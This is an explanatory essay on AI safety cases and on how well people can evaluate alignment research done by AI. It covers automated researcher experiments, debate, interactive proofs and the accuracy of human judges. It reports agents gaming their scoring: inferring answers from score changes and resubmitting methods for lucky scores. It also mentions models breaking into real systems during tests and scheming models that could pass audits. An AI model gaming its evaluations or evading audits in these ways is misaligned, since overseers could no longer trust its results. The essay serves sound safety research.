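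People can also evaluate the process that produced the research. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it. For an AI that does research, assessors can look at similar evidence, such as how it behaves on tasks that people can check and what scientists can learn from its internal workings. If they can tell from this evidence how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones, they can rely less on their own reading of its papers.

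Carlsmith also expects AI companies to work on these problems for commercial reasons. They want AI systems that can develop drugs or business strategies, and they will struggle to sell these systems if nobody can tell good work from bad. But a poor business strategy usually does less damage than a mistaken safety assessment, so a method good enough for judging business strategies may not be good enough for judging safety assessments.

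Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly a philosophical project, because someone has to turn many kinds of experimental evidence into one accurate estimate of risk. That is close to the problem with the ten studies, so he agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about which work is hardest to evaluate. He is more confident that people can do enough of this work themselves to get expert-level AI researchers, and that those researchers can then help with the rest. His confidence depends on the experiments showing how AI systems behave on tasks whose results nobody can check.

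### Automated researchers with a measurable target

Anthropic has tested part of this idea. In April 2026, it published an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. This is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

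(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (best score − weak model's score).

The best score here is the strong model's score after training on the correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the best score is 80%, recovering 0.23 of the gap means scoring 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 means scoring 79.4%.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of questions about which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 on the same questions within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

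The agents also exploited the scoring system in ways the researchers had not predicted. For example, they could work out the correct answer to a test question by changing their answer and seeing whether the score went up. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them ignore the weak model. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on new data. When the researchers tried two of the ideas on mathematics and coding questions, one worked on both and the other failed on coding. They also tried one idea in Anthropic's training system for Claude Sonnet 4, where it raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

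Researchers have also used agents to reduce specific safety failures. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced flattery of users, political bias and other problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures, including deception, power seeking and inventing unsupported facts. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and sharing the results.

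Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another, the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, while the ordinary average is 50%. A method that fails to improve on one benchmark gets a combined score of zero.

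Anthropic's summary gives scores of between 26% and 96% across the ten failures. The best-scoring method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the failure in Petri, a tool that puts models through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

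The agents did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, whose ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The comparison was unequal because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the best AI method for each failure was selected from roughly 150 attempts. Some of its lead must therefore be luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. They note that the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, so an agent that pursued a high score more strongly might be harder to catch.

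One part of the study came closer to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Petri was also the measure Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

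These results are strong evidence that AI agents can find useful training methods when they have a good measure of success. They also show that alignment researchers can get some feedback safely, at least on known failures in current models. The methods worked on tests the agents had never seen, so the agents probably hadn't just found quirks of particular benchmarks.

The results do not show whether the benchmarks and audits predict how a more capable model will behave after release. A scheming model that recognised the tests might pass all of them. Chen and colleagues also did not ask the agents to combine the results into a probability that a model was safe. They chose problems where benchmarks can measure whether a fix works, partly to avoid the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe. They warn that their results may not extend to those tasks, so both papers can be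 right.

### Training on easier tasks

Developers can prepare an agent for work that people cannot check by training it on similar work that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that must design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Its developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, a task they can score. To predict the results well, the agent might have to learn what makes models behave honestly.

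But the agent might learn only what makes models pass those tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, the training will be flawed too. The developers cannot find this out by scoring the agent's new experiments. They chose the easier task because they could not score the harder one.

Researchers could still study how well such training carries over. They could train an agent on easy tasks, give it a research question that scientists answered after its training data ended, and compare its answer with theirs. Or they could choose tasks that experts can judge and ask non-experts to supervise the agent, with the experts' answers as a check. Good results would make Carlsmith's position more plausible, but they might not hold for questions that human experts have not managed to answer.

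### Breaking a judgement into parts

People may be able to check a long argument more reliably in small pieces. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out mathematically when such checks justify accepting a claim. In one of their examples, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. An organiser picks requirements at random, such as whether a speaker is free at a given time, and checks them against fixed records. The organiser accepts the schedule after enough successful checks and rejects it after a single failure.

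Suppose a bad schedule breaks a tenth of its requirements. The chance that 29 random checks all miss the problem is 0.9²⁹, or less than 5%, however long the schedule is. But if the schedule breaks only one requirement in a thousand, 29 checks will miss the problem 97% of the time. A safety assessment that depends on one false assumption is more like the second case, since random checks would probably miss that assumption.

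Extra checks also create more chances for human error. If the organiser wrongly fails a correct entry 2% of the time, a perfect schedule passes all 29 checks only about 56% of the time (0.98²⁹). Zhang and colleagues show that small checks can meet a chosen standard of reliability when one big check cannot, if each small check is easy enough for a person to do accurately.

Their proof requires claims that are definitely true or false, and known limits on how often each kind of mistake occurs. A schedule meets these conditions, but many parts of a safety assessment do not. For example, experts may disagree about whether an experiment on a small model that was deliberately made deceptive is relevant to a large model that may be deceptive on its own. They may still disagree after separating that question from every other. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with AI models standing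 in for the human checker. They also cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable.

Breaking up the judgement would still help if the parts were easier to judge than the whole, but the assessor would then have to combine the answers. If those answers are probabilities that depend on the same uncertain assumptions, combining them raises the same problem as the ten studies, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods do not solve it.

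### Debate and human judges

In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Proponents hope that exposing a flaw in a false argument will be easier than defending the argument, so that the judge only has to understand the disputed step.

Recent experiments suggest that debate can help people judge correctly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges gave the right answer 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a gain that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.028). They were still wrong more than four times in ten. On related subtopics, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the paper's test provides no evidence that this gain was more than chance (p = 1.0).

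AI judges did not benefit in the same way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more positive about them, but it tests something different, which is how debate compares with other ways for a weak judge to reward a stronger model during training. A judge could give better rewards after a debate than after hearing from one model, yet still be bad at correcting its own mistaken beliefs. The paper also cites a study by Engels and colleagues of four kinds of oversight game. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

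People also tend to believe a system that they know is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question an OpenAI model from 2023, which they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75%, the model's own accuracy, by accepting every answer it gave.

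Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate when the model was wrong. Such a trade may be worthwhile in a safety assessment, where approving an unsafe model could be much worse than delaying a safe one. However, their stated probabilities were less accurate than those of people who had not seen both arguments. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

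Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either alone. They think this was partly because the participants knew some things that the model did not. That advantage will shrink as models learn more. An assessor checking whether a model is trustworthy also cannot default to accepting its answers.

Asking more people will not help if none of them can judge the question. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experienced practitioners predicted the results of 50 A/B tests. Individually they were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50, no better than chance. The paper attributes the vote's failure to shared errors, but a majority of independent guessers would also be right about half the time.

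### What a safety case could claim

Suppose a company wants to release a model built mainly to advise on research and strategy. In its safety case, the company could make fairly precise claims about behaviour it has measured. If the model shows no deception in 3,000 independent test conversations, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of detectable deception in conversations like these is below 0.1%, because a model with a higher rate would pass all 3,000 less than 5% of the time.

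The claim applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. After several of its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It called designing representative alignment tests an open research problem.

The company could publish its estimate of the probability of scheming together with the assumptions behind it. Based on the ten studies above, it could report about 0.02% if the shared assumption holds, and about 2.5% after allowing a 10% chance that it does not. Reviewers could then dispute the 10%, which is the judgement that matters most. They would not see it if the safety case gave only the lower figure.

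The company could also report how good the model's advice is on questions with known answers, such as questions about completed research projects the model has never seen. Those results would not justify a claim that the model's advice about a new research direction or a national policy is correct. The company might not even be able to give a meaningful error rate for that kind of advice, because nobody has a representative set of such questions with answers to check against.

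A narrower use would be easier to defend. If researchers test each of the model's suggestions in a small, reversible experiment before relying on it, most bad suggestions will only waste time and money. The safety case would then have to show that researchers do test the suggestions, that the experiments are safe, and that the model cannot act on its own advice, but not that the advice is usually right.

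Using the same model to help decide whether its successor is safe would require a much stronger case. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the company would need to estimate the probability that the model is scheming and the probability that people can assess its research well enough to judge the next model. The experiments on automated researchers do not measure the second probability. Small risks also add up over a series of releases. If each of five successive models had an independent 2.5% chance of being an undetected schemer, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. That chance would be lower if all five assessments depended on the same assumption, but a false assumption could then make all five wrong.
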